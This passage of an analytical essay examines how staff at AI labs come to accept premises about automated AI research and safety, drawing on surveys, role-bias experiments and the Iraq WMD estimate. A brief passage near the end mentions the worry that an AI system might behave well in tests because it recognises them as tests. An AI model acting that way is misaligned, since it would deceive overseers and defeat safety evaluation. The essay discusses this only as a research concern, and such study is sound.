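The most important method premise at these companies is that AI will help make later AI safe. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will work out how to build safer successors. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, restated the idea in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned. In the same post he called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow things down.

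Some lab employees seem to believe that AI will take over much of AI research, because they have watched it happen. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote beside his signature that models do more of the work every month, including designing and analysing experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions. Both said either that they didn't know where this would end or that the world wasn't ready for it.

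The second claim is that this help will be enough to keep the resulting systems safe, and the public statements about it are gloomy. Hubinger said there was no plan yet. Marks said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Carlsmith had spent much of the previous year writing up the most promising plan he could find, which was essentially to get lucky or get AI to solve the problem. He thought the plan was "nowhere near good enough", and working through the details had made him more pessimistic.

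All three went on working on safety at Anthropic, which looks like acceptance in Bratman's sense. They may think the plan is unlikely to succeed, but a safety researcher has to plan for worlds in which her work can make a difference, much as Bratman's soldier has to plan for surviving the day. Their staying doesn't prove acceptance, because a person can believe that AI will be useful for safety research, doubt that it will be sufficient, and do the research without assuming anything she doubts. To show that they accept that AI's help will be sufficient, an outsider would need to find a decision that makes sense only on that assumption, such as a schedule with no time set aside in case AI falls short.

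At Google DeepMind, Rohin Shah and colleagues planned to test their safety measures on each generation of models. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on safety there, described a gap in that approach when he signed the letter. "We can test whether an AI behaves well," he wrote, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well "when it matters". Shah and Alex Irpan, the plan's first two authors, signed too. Signing doesn't show that they doubt their premise of continuity, since they may only want more time in case it fails.

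### The people who have not spoken

The people quoted so far chose to speak, so they are not a representative sample of lab staff. There seems to be no published representative survey of whether employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta believe these premises. The closest evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers in general.

| Source | Who took part | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey, as Nolan reports it | Machine learning researchers | The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe |
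| RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* | Over 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government | Existential threat was mostly not what worried them |
| Tech Brew (2025) | Respondents inside and outside the AI industry | 40% said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% wanted to push ahead |
| Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* | AI researchers | More than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development |

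The first two rows may be compatible, though they seem to conflict. RAI UK reports on a team at University College London that asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could easily answer "misinformation" because she thinks it far more likely. Answers to an open question show what is on people's minds but give little evidence of how likely they think each risk is.

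The 5% figure also makes lab staff look less unusual than the headlines did. If the typical machine learning researcher gives extinction a one in twenty chance, a lab could hire from the field at random and most of its researchers would still sincerely think that AI *could* kill everyone.

Tech Brew reports separate results for people who work in the AI industry, who were more permissive on a question about what AI companies should be allowed to do. But the industry includes thousands of firms that will never train a frontier model.

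The best comparison comes from a much smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had left one, and most of the rest came from universities, other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least six of the 11 current and former lab researchers must have done so. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth.

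The interviewees were anonymous by default, so they had little reason to promote their employers. Their interviews are therefore among the few pieces of evidence that come close to the test of private odds. But Field and colleagues invited 182 people and only 25 agreed. They found ten of those 25 through personal contacts, including contacts from a training programme for safety researchers. People who worry about the subject were probably more likely to agree.

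There is hardly any evidence for some companies. Meta had 62 signers on the letter's first day, and thezvi noted that xAI, Elon Musk's lab, was conspicuously missing. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, said that its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but he was generalizing about thousands of people while explaining why he had quit the industry. Some OpenAI employees are clearly worried. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control is "entirely possible if we do not act".

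### Three ways to end up agreeing

Suppose half of a lab's staff say they believe its risk premise, compared with a fifth of researchers elsewhere. The staff might have believed it before they were hired, or they might have arrived doubting it and been persuaded. They might also only accept it as a working assumption, and say "we believe" because their colleagues talk that way.

The first explanation requires only modest assumptions. Suppose a fifth of all researchers believe the premise, and believers are four times as likely as others to apply and take the job. Believers and non-believers then join in equal numbers (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1), so half of the new staff are believers even though nobody has changed their mind. Selective hiring can also filter out worried people, which leogao thought happened at OpenAI.

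Selection of this kind probably explains part of the difference between the labs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and have pitched their company as the more safety-minded one ever since, so worried people have had a reason to choose it. That fits Coxon's contrast between the two workforces and Anthropic's share of signers, which is three times OpenAI's. But the signatures would look much the same if Anthropic's staff had changed their minds after joining, or if they found it easier to sign a letter with their chief executive's name on it.

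Marks's remark that senior employees are more concerned is just as hard to interpret. Senior people may see stronger evidence, or may have joined early, when the company attracted mostly worried people. Worried people may also be more likely to be promoted at Anthropic. Or years of making the company's case may have persuaded them, an effect psychologists have studied in experiments.

A lab could find out by asking recruits for their credences on their first day and again two years later, and asking researchers elsewhere the same questions. Suppose recruits go from 20% to 30% on some catastrophe, while outsiders go from 10% to 15%. The initial 10-point gap is selection. Outsiders rose by 5 points, presumably because of public evidence, and recruits rose by 10. The other 5 points came from inside the lab, through either better evidence, such as unreleased models, or drift toward the lab's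 view. Comparing each recruit's private answers with what she says in meetings would show how much of the agreement is acceptance without belief.

Before he started, Carlsmith published his credence in catastrophe, his doubts about the company and his guess at its median view, which give something like a first-day answer for one person. He joined under terms that let him keep writing about AI. He said his views might move towards his colleagues' and didn't promise to resist if he found good reasons. When he signed the letter eight months later, his comment pointed readers to his March essay on restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

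## Does arguing for a position make people believe it?

Joe Carlsmith thought his views might move towards his colleagues' once he worked at Anthropic. If they have, he may have heard good arguments there, or the work itself may have changed his mind. Laura Soter's account of acceptance suggests that working from a premise shouldn't be enough on its own to make someone believe it.

### Why acceptance alone should not turn into belief

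According to Soter, accepting something against one's own belief means repeatedly stopping that belief from having its usual effects, which she calls *gating*. Ruth's forecast would normally lead her to start long studies and plan for 2030. To work from the two-year premise, she has to notice each time her forecast is about to shape a decision, block it, and work out what the premise implies instead. Her forecast stays at 30%, so she has to keep accepting the premise with each decision she makes after the meeting where her team chose it.

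Soter supports this account with research on emotion. Someone who keeps a straight face after bad news is still upset, and experiments have found that holding the expression back takes effort and makes people worse at other demanding tasks. Soter argues that people use the same mental mechanisms on their beliefs when they accept something else. This is an inference, since the experiments were about feelings, not working premises, but it fits what Ruth notices about herself.

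It also predicts that when Ruth is tired or busy, she will slip back to her own forecast, as she does when she pencils in a task for 2030. These slips take her away from the team's premise, so lapses of attention can't explain a rise in her credence from 30% to 70% over two years.

Some philosophers would predict the opposite because they hold that people automatically believe whatever they think about. On this view, which goes back to Spinoza, disbelieving takes effort. Peters (2017), in *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, names Ruth Millikan, Eric Mandelbaum and Neil Levy among its supporters. *Evidence for Spinozan “Unbelieving” in the Right Inferior Prefrontal Cortex* offers some support for this view from brain imaging. Participants in a shell game thought about a dog's hiding place, sometimes believing the dog was there and sometimes only wanting or imagining it to be there.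 A part of the brain that the researchers associate with inhibition was more active when participants thought of a hiding place without believing the dog was there.

If the Spinozans are right, a distracted Ruth would drift towards the two-year premise. An experimenter could compare the two accounts by asking people to plan from a premise they doubt, keeping them busy with a second task, and seeing which way their estimates shift. Until someone runs that experiment, Soter's prediction seems more plausible for Ruth, who already has a considered forecast. The Spinozan prediction may be right for a new colleague who heard the date in his first week without having thought about it before.

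Soter accepts that a person who accepts a premise for years will look for different evidence and weigh it differently, and may end up with different beliefs without meaning to. Soter also suggests that someone who expects to accept a premise for a long time, and in many settings, may find it easier to try to believe it. Ruth's colleague never has to cross anything out. Ruth could save herself that trouble by reading only the forecasts that agree with the team, though Soter warns that this is a suspect way to form beliefs.

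### Arguing one side

Competitive debating is a good test of whether people argue themselves into a view, because organisers assign sides by lot. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. In each round, some teams argue for a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of free movement, and others against it. All teams learn the motion 15 minutes before they start and may not research it.

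The researchers questioned the debaters after those 15 minutes, before anyone had spoken, and again after the hour-long debate. They asked how likely certain factual claims were to be true, each of which would help one side if it were. They also asked how likely it was that the teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, which depends on the strength of the case rather than the speaker's skill. More accurate answers to both questions gave the debaters a better chance of a cash prize. Finally, the debaters divided some money between a neutral charity and one whose cause was close to the motion.

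Before the debate, the two sides already differed by 7 percentage points on the facts and 6 on which side would win other debates. Their donations to the charities were similar, although a small difference appeared afterwards. After they had heard the other side for an hour, the gaps were still about 5 points and 8 points. The debaters had taken in some of their opponents' case, since they could name more opposing arguments than before. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. At the two tournaments where the researchers asked again on the second day, the gap on the facts was still about 80% of its size just after the debates.

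These are gaps between two sides that moved in opposite directions. The judges, who argued for neither side, gave factual answers between the two, so each side had moved by perhaps 3 or 4 points. If Ruth spent 15 minutes preparing a talk in favour of the two-year premise and shifted as much, she would go from 30% to about 34%, still far below 70%.

Part of the cause seems to be that people look for reasons on one side and then forget that they did. On average, the debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance accounts for 14% of the shift on the facts and 44% of the shift on who would win elsewhere. The same thing can happen to someone who spends an hour listing reasons to buy a house and five minutes listing reasons not to. Her list of reasons to buy will be longer regardless of the house's merits.

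Law students who argue for one side also become more likely to predict that it will win. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020), 391 law students argued or judged a real insider-trading case in class, as if before the US Supreme Court, and then predicted who would win. Most had learned their role only about 40 minutes earlier. About 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of those who had played judges.

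A 30-point gap could arise even if most students weren't biased by their role. Suppose 20% would have picked the government and 50% the defendant whatever role they had, and only the remaining 30% followed their role. The figures would then be exactly those Spamann found. This is one possible explanation, but the data can't confirm it.

Reminding students to be neutral did not clearly reduce the bias. In two of the six semesters, half the students read a message saying that they had been advocates but should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points among those who saw the message and 31 among those in the same kind of class who didn't, a difference well within the range of chance. Spamann also reports an experiment by Christoph Engel and Andreas Glöckner in which the bias lasted after people had given up their role and had nothing left to gain from it.

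Spamann's students had barely studied their case, but longer study doesn't seem to remove the bias. Eigen and Listokin (2012), in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?*, surveyed students after moot-court competitions (practice appeals) at four US law schools over two years. According to Spamann, the typical student had spent more than 30 hours on the case. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had been assigned.

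Eigen and Listokin also found that writing instructors rated their more overconfident students as worse advocates. Among the debaters, those whose beliefs matched their side scored slightly better, though the evidence was weak. Neither result gives a lab much reason to expect better spokespeople from hiring true believers.

### When people learn their role

A well-known bargaining experiment shows that it matters *when* people learn which side they are on. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other the driver. Both had to guess what a real judge had awarded, say what would be fair, and then try to settle.

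Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after writing down their guesses. Those who knew their role first disagreed much more. The design is based on the idea that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate one has already made (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*).

The effect was smaller when other researchers repeated the experiment in 2019, and smaller still among the debaters. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A gap of 0.26 means that the typical debater for the motion gave a higher answer than roughly 60% of the debaters against it. With a gap of 1, the figure would be 84%.

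| Experiment | What people judged | Gap (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, 1995 | The judge's award | 0.93 |
| | A fair settlement | 1.09 |
| Bargaining, 2019 replication | The judge's award | 0.39 |
| | A fair settlement | 0.65 |
| Debaters, before the debate | Facts that help one side | 0.26 |
| | Who would win in other rooms | 0.23 |

Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effect they found among debaters, averaged over their three questions, is about a fifth of the average in seven earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that the difference may arise because journals prefer large effects and laboratory researchers choose topics on which people are easily swayed. The debaters' figures are probably a safer basis for guessing about working life.

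Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce the bias, at least in the laboratory. In *Creating Convergence*, a follow-up with the same lawsuit, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked half of 98 business students to do this before they guessed the award. The motorcyclist's guess was on average $4,676 higher than the driver's in those pairs, compared with $21,783 higher in the others, and 96% of those pairs settled, compared with 65% of the others. In the team's earlier research, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected their opponent to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

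### Experts who argue nothing

People can lean towards their employer's side without arguing for it. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were. All of them read the same files, but the researchers led some to believe the prosecution had hired them and others to believe the defence had. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

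The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations on a checklist that leaves a lot to the expert's judgement, and was smaller on one that consists mostly of facts from the offender's record. The experts were working professionals using the standard tools of their field, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the gap. Staff at an AI lab make a similar judgement when they decide whether an ambiguous test result puts a model over a danger threshold, and the experiment suggests that a precise scoring rule would protect them from bias better than their expertise would.

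Debaters with more years of experience showed about half the usual bias on factual claims, but as much as usual on how strong their side's case was.

### Discomfort and repetition

Another old explanation is the theory of *cognitive dissonance*, which holds that acting against one's own opinion is unpleasant, so a person who can't take back what she did may change her opinion to feel better. In the classic 1959 test, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then paid them to tell somebody else that it was enjoyable. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' summary of the results, people who got $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than people who got nothing, on a scale from −5 to 5. People who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher than those who got nothing. The usual interpretation is that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the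 people who got $1 came to see the task as more interesting.

If cognitive dissonance were the main cause of drift, we would expect little of it at AI labs. Their researchers are very well paid, which makes them more like the participants in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment who got $20, and who changed their minds less than those who got $1. But under the theory, people also change their minds more when they have freely chosen what they did, and lab staff chose their employer.

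The evidence for the effect of choice has become much weaker. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a later version of the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. Some wrote an essay against their own opinion after the researchers had stressed that they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same kind of essay with little choice, and a third group wrote on a neutral subject. Dissonance theory predicts the most change among people who felt free to refuse, but their attitudes were no closer to their essay than those of people who had little choice.

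Both groups ended up closer to the position they had defended than the people who wrote a neutral essay did, so writing the case for a view seems to move people towards it, whether or not they chose to write it. This is roughly what one would expect if the cause is the one-sided search for reasons. The experiment tested only one way of producing dissonance, so it doesn't rule dissonance out. But it removes the best support for the idea that employees drift because they are uncomfortable at having chosen their job.

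Repetition is a much better established cause of belief. People rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before, probably because familiar sentences are easier to process and they take that ease as a sign of truth. Alice Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies in *The Truth About the Truth* and found that repeated statements were rated about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) showed people some statements up to 27 times and found that the ratings kept rising, but most of the gain came with the second showing.

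The statements in these studies are mostly trivia, on which the participants have no firm opinion, so the results are a poor guide to Ruth, who has read the forecasts and made one of her own. They are more relevant to the researcher on her team who has spent a year planning around the two-year premise without making a forecast. He hears the date in every planning meeting, and when somebody asks him whether it is right, he may have little to go on except how familiar it sounds. Even for him, the hundredth meeting probably adds much less to his belief in the date than the second did.

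### From debaters to lab staff

The debaters and law students in these experiments were trying to persuade somebody, whereas Ruth mostly plans. None of the studies tested whether using a claim as a planning premise, without ever arguing for it, makes people more confident that it is true. The results therefore apply best to staff whose job is to make the lab's case, such as those who recruit researchers or brief politicians. They also apply to Ruth when she is writing a conference talk.

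The experimenters also assigned sides at random, so they could tell that the role had caused the bias. Lab staff choose their employer, and many agreed with it before they applied. Someone who already thinks the two-year premise is 90% likely can't become much more confident in it. The effect should matter more for people who came for the salary or the research and started out with doubts.

In one of Spamann's six semesters, students learned their role five days before class, and they were no more biased than students who learned it on the day of class. This suggests that most of the effect appears quickly and then stops growing, although one semester isn't enough to rule out some growth. None of these experiments followed anyone for a month, let alone for the years that people stay at a lab.

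But an employee, unlike a debater, argues the same side week after week. After an hour of debate, left- and right-leaning debaters disagreed less about the facts, but the gap between people arguing opposite sides stayed about the same. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people continue to have a reason to argue their side. If so, a lab's spokesperson might never get the chance to return to their earlier views.

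Lab staff also see real evidence, which should limit how far their beliefs drift, though how much probably depends on the premise. The two-year premise will turn out true or false by a known date, and staff can compare it with test results in the meantime. Nobody can check in the same way whether the world is better off for having one more careful lab at the front. Experienced debaters were less biased about facts but no less biased about the strength of their case, so beliefs about the race premise may drift more than beliefs about a forecast.

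The closest evidence from working life comes from finance. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who put their own savings into the poorly performing funds they earned commission for selling, and a study of mortgage company sales staff around the 2007–8 crisis, whose own property investments did worse than those of people outside the business. These people had years of experience, saw real prices, and lost their own money. They may well have come to believe their own sales talk. But optimists about property are also more likely to sell mortgages, and people weren't randomly assigned to these jobs.

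An employer's influence can push people in different directions. A safety team's job is to find dangers, and a product team's job is to release products. If role bias affects a lab's staff as it affected Murrie's experts, it should make the safety team somewhat too worried and the product team somewhat too relaxed. When a lab's safety staff are more alarmed than its product staff, an outsider should allow for this bias, and also for the possibility that the safety staff know more about the subject.

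### Drift or learning?

None of this shows that a newcomer who moves towards the organization's view does so without good reason. She may have learned something from unreleased models, or from hearing the full version of arguments she had known only from a bad summary.

Ruth can roughly check which it is by asking how strong her new evidence would have to be. A credence of 0.3 means odds of 3 to 7, and a credence of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3, which are about 5.4 times as high. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, she should make that move only if what she has seen is about 5.4 times as likely when automation is two years away as when it isn't.

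Suppose the most striking thing she has seen is an unreleased model that finished a month-long research project alone. She thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing this by now if the premise is true and a 30% chance if it is false. This evidence doubles her odds from 3 to 7 to 6 to 7, which raises her credence from 30% to 46%. If she now says 70%, she needs other evidence for the remaining 24 points, and if she can't find any, they are probably drift.

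This check's weak point is that Ruth supplies the 60% and the 30% herself, and her job may have biased those too. She can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a memo makes an argument that should multiply her odds by 1.5, taking her from 30% to 39%. Five colleagues read it and each repeat the argument to her in their own words. If she treats them as five separate reasons, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 five times and reaches 76%. Most of that change is drift, even though the argument was sound and all five colleagues were sincere.

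A newcomer can also make the opposite mistake of giving colleagues' views no weight. Organisers assign debaters their sides by lot, so being told to defend a motion is no evidence that it is right. But when hundreds of well-informed people settle on a premise after looking at unpublished results, their agreement is some evidence for it. How strong that evidence is depends on how many of them judged the premise for themselves.

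A lab could measure drift properly by assigning people to positions at random, as the debaters were assigned to sides. It would put new recruits on either a team that plans on automation in two years or one that plans on five, and give both teams the same access to models and results. If the first team had higher credences in the two-year premise a year later, the evidence couldn't explain the difference. As Spamann points out about the law students, when people divided only by chance make different predictions, somebody must be wrong, though the experiment wouldn't show which team.

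Few managers would assign jobs that way. It would be much easier to use the exercise that worked on the business students, which here would mean having people write down the best case against the premise before they state their credence. If Ruth's 70% falls to 45% when she has to list the reasons why automation might be late, she had probably been neglecting them. Asking her to be objective would be easier still, but Spamann's message did more or less that.

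The timing of a change in Ruth's credence is also a clue to whether she has learned something. If she has, her credence might jump in the week when a new model does something she had thought was years away. A gradual rise over a quiet quarter is suspicious, because the premise has a deadline. After three months in which little happens, automation has less time to arrive, so her credence should have fallen a little.

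## How does a team come to treat an assumption as a fact?

A team can come to treat an assumption as a fact without any of its members changing their minds. Ruth could still give the two-year premise a 30% chance at the end of 2027 and find that everyone around her speaks of it as settled. The people who chose the date only have to pass it on without mentioning their doubts.

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1958) describes *uncertainty absorption*, in which someone draws a conclusion from evidence and passes on the conclusion without the evidence. The recipient may distrust the conclusion but can rarely check it, so she has to decide how far to trust the sender. A company could hardly run any other way, since an accountant who needs next year's sales forecast doesn't want the notes from every sales call. But everyone who uses the forecast then depends on the sender to mention how uncertain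 it is.

### From a forecast to common knowledge

Suppose the two-year date began with a forecaster at Ruth's company named Omar, who wrote a twenty-page memo in December 2026. The wording might change like this:

| Where it appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Omar's memo | "I put automation by December 2028 at 30%, but I could be talked into 15% or 45%. Here is why." | Nothing |
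| The memo's summary | "There is a 30% chance of automation by December 2028." | The evidence and the range |
| Notes of Ruth's team meeting | "Automation by December 2028 is a real possibility and preparing is cheap, so we will plan on it." | The number |
| The team's calendar | "December 2028: AI research automated" | The reason for planning on it |
| Another team's budget request | "Since AI will automate research by the end of 2028, we should stop hiring junior researchers." | The fact that anybody chose the date |
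| Lunch with a new hire, late 2027 | "We've only got about a year left of doing this ourselves." | Any way to trace it |

Nobody in the table lies, and most of the steps only shorten the wording. The budget request is the most harmful step. Ruth's team chose the date for a cheap precaution, but the request uses it to justify a decision that probably needs a much higher credence.

Ruth accepted the premise while doubting it, and she might drift into believing it. The new hire believed it from the start because well-informed people told him it was true, which is usually a good reason to believe something. If he asks around, several colleagues will confirm the date, but all of them may have got it from the calendar.

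Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, tested one such step. They had 540 people listen to one-minute forecasts about house prices or a company's revenue and pass them on in voice messages, with a bonus for doing so faithfully. Some forecasts sounded well supported and others shaky. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling.

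The retellings kept most of the claim but almost no information about how reliable it was. Listeners to the originals could easily tell a well-supported forecast from a shaky one, but that difference shrank by 91% among listeners to the retellings. The difference between forecasts of a rise and a fall shrank by only 34%. Only about a third of the retellings mentioned reliability.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, the speakers remembered how reliable the forecast had sounded about as well as people who had just heard it. They also thought that mentioning reliability would help them earn the bonus nearly as much as mentioning the claim would. The forecast's reliability just didn't come to mind while they were talking.

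However, retelling made shaky forecasts sound firmer and well-supported ones sound weaker. It could therefore make Omar's 30% sound like an average forecast, but it probably wouldn't make it sound certain. The number would sound certain only after people started building on it.

### The truck and the 500 tons

In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies, stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". It estimated that Iraq probably had at least 100 tons of chemical agents and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the past year. After the 2003 invasion, US investigators found no substantial stockpile of chemical weapons and no credible sign that Iraq had made any since 1991, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a presidential commission's 2005 report.

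The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) traces how the agencies arrived at these claims. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and tried to finish analysing the prewar material before considering what came to light after the war. One cause they found was *layering*, which they defined as "building an intelligence assessment primarily using previous judgments without substantial new intelligence reporting". The committee considered layering legitimate and often useful, but criticised the agencies for doing it "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments".

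The larger estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile began with a tanker truck parked at a small ammunition store in a barracks at al Musayyib in 2002. Analysts identified it as a decontamination vehicle of a kind Iraq had used around chemical weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, so they took it as a possible sign of such weapons there. Cargo trucks were coming and going, and the analysts judged that Iraq might be moving chemical munitions. They then reasoned that if it was, it must have made them recently. From this they concluded that Iraq had resumed producing mustard agent and three nerve agents, and they raised the upper estimate of the stockpile, which earlier assessments had put at 100 tons or less.

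Every step was open to doubt. A State Department analyst told the committee that such trucks have several uses, including fire safety, and that ordinary munitions need fire trucks too. The committee received no other intelligence from before the estimate confirming that the cargo was chemical. Even if it was, moving chemical weapons doesn't show that Iraq was making them. UN inspectors had reported in 1998 that Iraq couldn't account for more than 550 shells filled with mustard agent, and that its old mustard agent was still usable. The cargo could have been those shells.

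If an analyst had given each of the three steps a 60% chance of being right, assuming the one before it was, the chance that all three were right would have been 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Iraq might still have had new weapons unconnected to the truck, but then the truck would not have been evidence of them.

Some of the doubts reached the printed estimate. In the main text, the agencies admitted that they had little specific information about the stockpile, and in a footnote they explained where the 500 tons came from. But the key judgments at the front, which busy readers rely on, referred to neither. In 2000 the agencies had written, "We believe that Iraq has chemical agent". The 2002 key judgments dropped "we believe". Analysts from several agencies later told the committee that "we judge" would have represented their views better.

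Analysts, the officers who collected intelligence, and their managers shared the assumption. No agency dissented from the chemical weapons section, although some of its analysts had reservations. The State Department's analyst thought the 500-ton figure had been calculated "very poorly", but let it stand because the text said "up to". The Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to delete "primarily" from the claim that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry primarily to make weapons. It lost the argument and didn't think the point was worth a footnote. The agencies also skipped outside review for lack of time, though a senior official told the committee that outsiders would have been "an amen chorus".

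Neither investigation found evidence that political pressure had distorted the estimate, so a group can apparently come to treat an assumption as a fact without such pressure. The case is weaker evidence of how often this happens. Investigators reviewed this estimate because it was disastrously wrong, and estimates that piled up judgements just as freely but turned out to be right don't usually get the same scrutiny.

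### Looking only where the premise points

A premise also affects what evidence a team collects. The Senate committee found that officers who ran human sources had guidance to find out where Iraq's banned weapons were and how many it was making, but none to find out *whether* it had any. Analysts and collectors tended to treat a source who reported weapons as valuable and one who denied them as lying or ignorant. A review published by the CIA found that the analysis relied on old information, mostly from before late 1998, and on "untested, long-held assumptions".

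The presidential commission thought the agencies had begun with a reasonable hypothesis, since Iraq had used chemical weapons and hidden its weapons programmes before. But it criticised how the hypothesis "hardened into a presumption" over time. Analysts began to require proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, and they read contrary evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. When Iraq said some aluminium tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, although the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

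Ruth's team could do something similar without any secret sources. It dropped the three-year study and now tests how well AI systems do research. After a year it has forty reports on new AI capabilities and none on what slows research down when AI does more of it, because nobody's project was about that. The team would have written much the same reports if automation were six years away, so they should barely change anyone's confidence in the two-year date, even though they look like strong support for it.

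Assumptions that something is dangerous are more prone to the kind of reasoning the commission describes. Safety researchers worry that an AI system might behave well during tests because it can tell that they are tests. That worry is sensible, as was the suspicion that Iraq was hiding things. But a researcher who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence of concealment can't learn anything from the test. Before running it, she should be able to name a result that would make her less worried.

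### When the people who remember leave

The people who know that a date was only an assumption also leave or become outnumbered by newer staff. The OpenAI employee leogao wrote in 2025 that the company had roughly doubled in size every year since leogao joined. If a company of 1,000 people adopts an assumption and then doubles in size each year, only a quarter of its staff two years later will have been there at the time, even if nobody leaves. If a fifth of the original staff leave each year, the share falls to 640 out of 4,000, or 16%.

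This arithmetic doesn't show that newcomers take premises for facts, and fast growth could also have the opposite effect. According to leogao, it splinters a company's culture because people who arrive from Google or Amazon bring their old habits. Someone with a different background may be the first to ask why a team plans on 2028, though she is less likely to do so when nothing in the calendar suggests that the date was a choice.

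### What lab staff say about pressure on their views

Doubters who stay may also go quiet. If Ruth gets tired of saying in every meeting that she thinks the premise is 30% likely, the new hire will hear only from her colleague, who thinks it is 90% likely.

Joe Carlsmith expected to feel some of this pressure. Before he started at Anthropic, he wrote that the company might be something of an echo chamber and that people easily absorb the opinions around them. He took seriously the worry that so many safety-minded people at one company could come to think alike, and he planned to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. He also expected that informal social pressure might affect what he said in public.

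In the discussion that followed, someone asked an Anthropic employee why he was comfortable accepting shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He answered that the shares had very little effect on his decisions, and that a person's social and professional surroundings seemed to distort their judgment far more. He guessed that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco mattered at least ten times as much as the shares to how somebody sees these questions. The pressures he admitted to included friends and colleagues, a secure job with high status, the fear of saying something wrong or hurtful, and the appeal of being in the know.

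This evidence is personal testimony rather than measurement. Carlsmith was only predicting, and the employee was ranking influences by introspection. Another participant objected that people don't notice everything that sways them, much as the negotiators in the lawsuit experiments missed their own bias. The employee's admission that friends and status matter is easier to believe than the conclusion that valuable shares don't, because that conclusion is much more convenient for someone who owns them.

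Some of this pressure comes from outside the employer. Many people in Berkeley who worry about AI don't work for a lab, and another participant pointed out that pessimists about AI face the same problem with their own friends.

### Keeping the label on

The obvious remedy is to state a premise's status wherever people use it. For Ruth's team the label might read: "Planning date, not a forecast. Credence 30%, December 2026. Chosen because being unprepared would be much worse than preparing early. Review in June 2027." Google DeepMind's published list of assumptions already gives reasons, so a lab wouldn't have to invent much.

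Some evidence suggests that including only a number in such a label may not help. In another version of their experiment, Graeber and colleagues had the forecasters say that they were 10% or more than 90% confident. Only about a quarter of the speakers passed that number on, and 89% of the difference in reliability still disappeared. Explicitly paying speakers to convey reliability helped only modestly.

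A reminder at the moment of speaking helped most. Just before each recording, the researchers asked speakers what they had to pass on, then displayed the answer in large red type while they talked. Nearly 80% then mentioned reliability. The loss of reliability was 39%, compared with 65% among people who had the same incentive but no reminder. The loss of the claim itself rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because the speakers had less room for it. So a label probably has to be short and sit in the calendar entry or the budget template, where people are about to repeat the date. "December 2028 (30%)" might survive several retellings in which a paragraph of explanation would be lost.

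These were strangers recording voice messages about the economy, and colleague who write to each other can look things up. But writing and labels didn't prevent the error in the Iraq estimate, which had a box listing the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. The claim that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons was listed there under "High Confidence". Whoever assigns a label can leave out the uncertainty in the underlying assumptions, and the label then makes the mistake look more careful than it is. A credence for a premise that depends on three others should be listed with those three.

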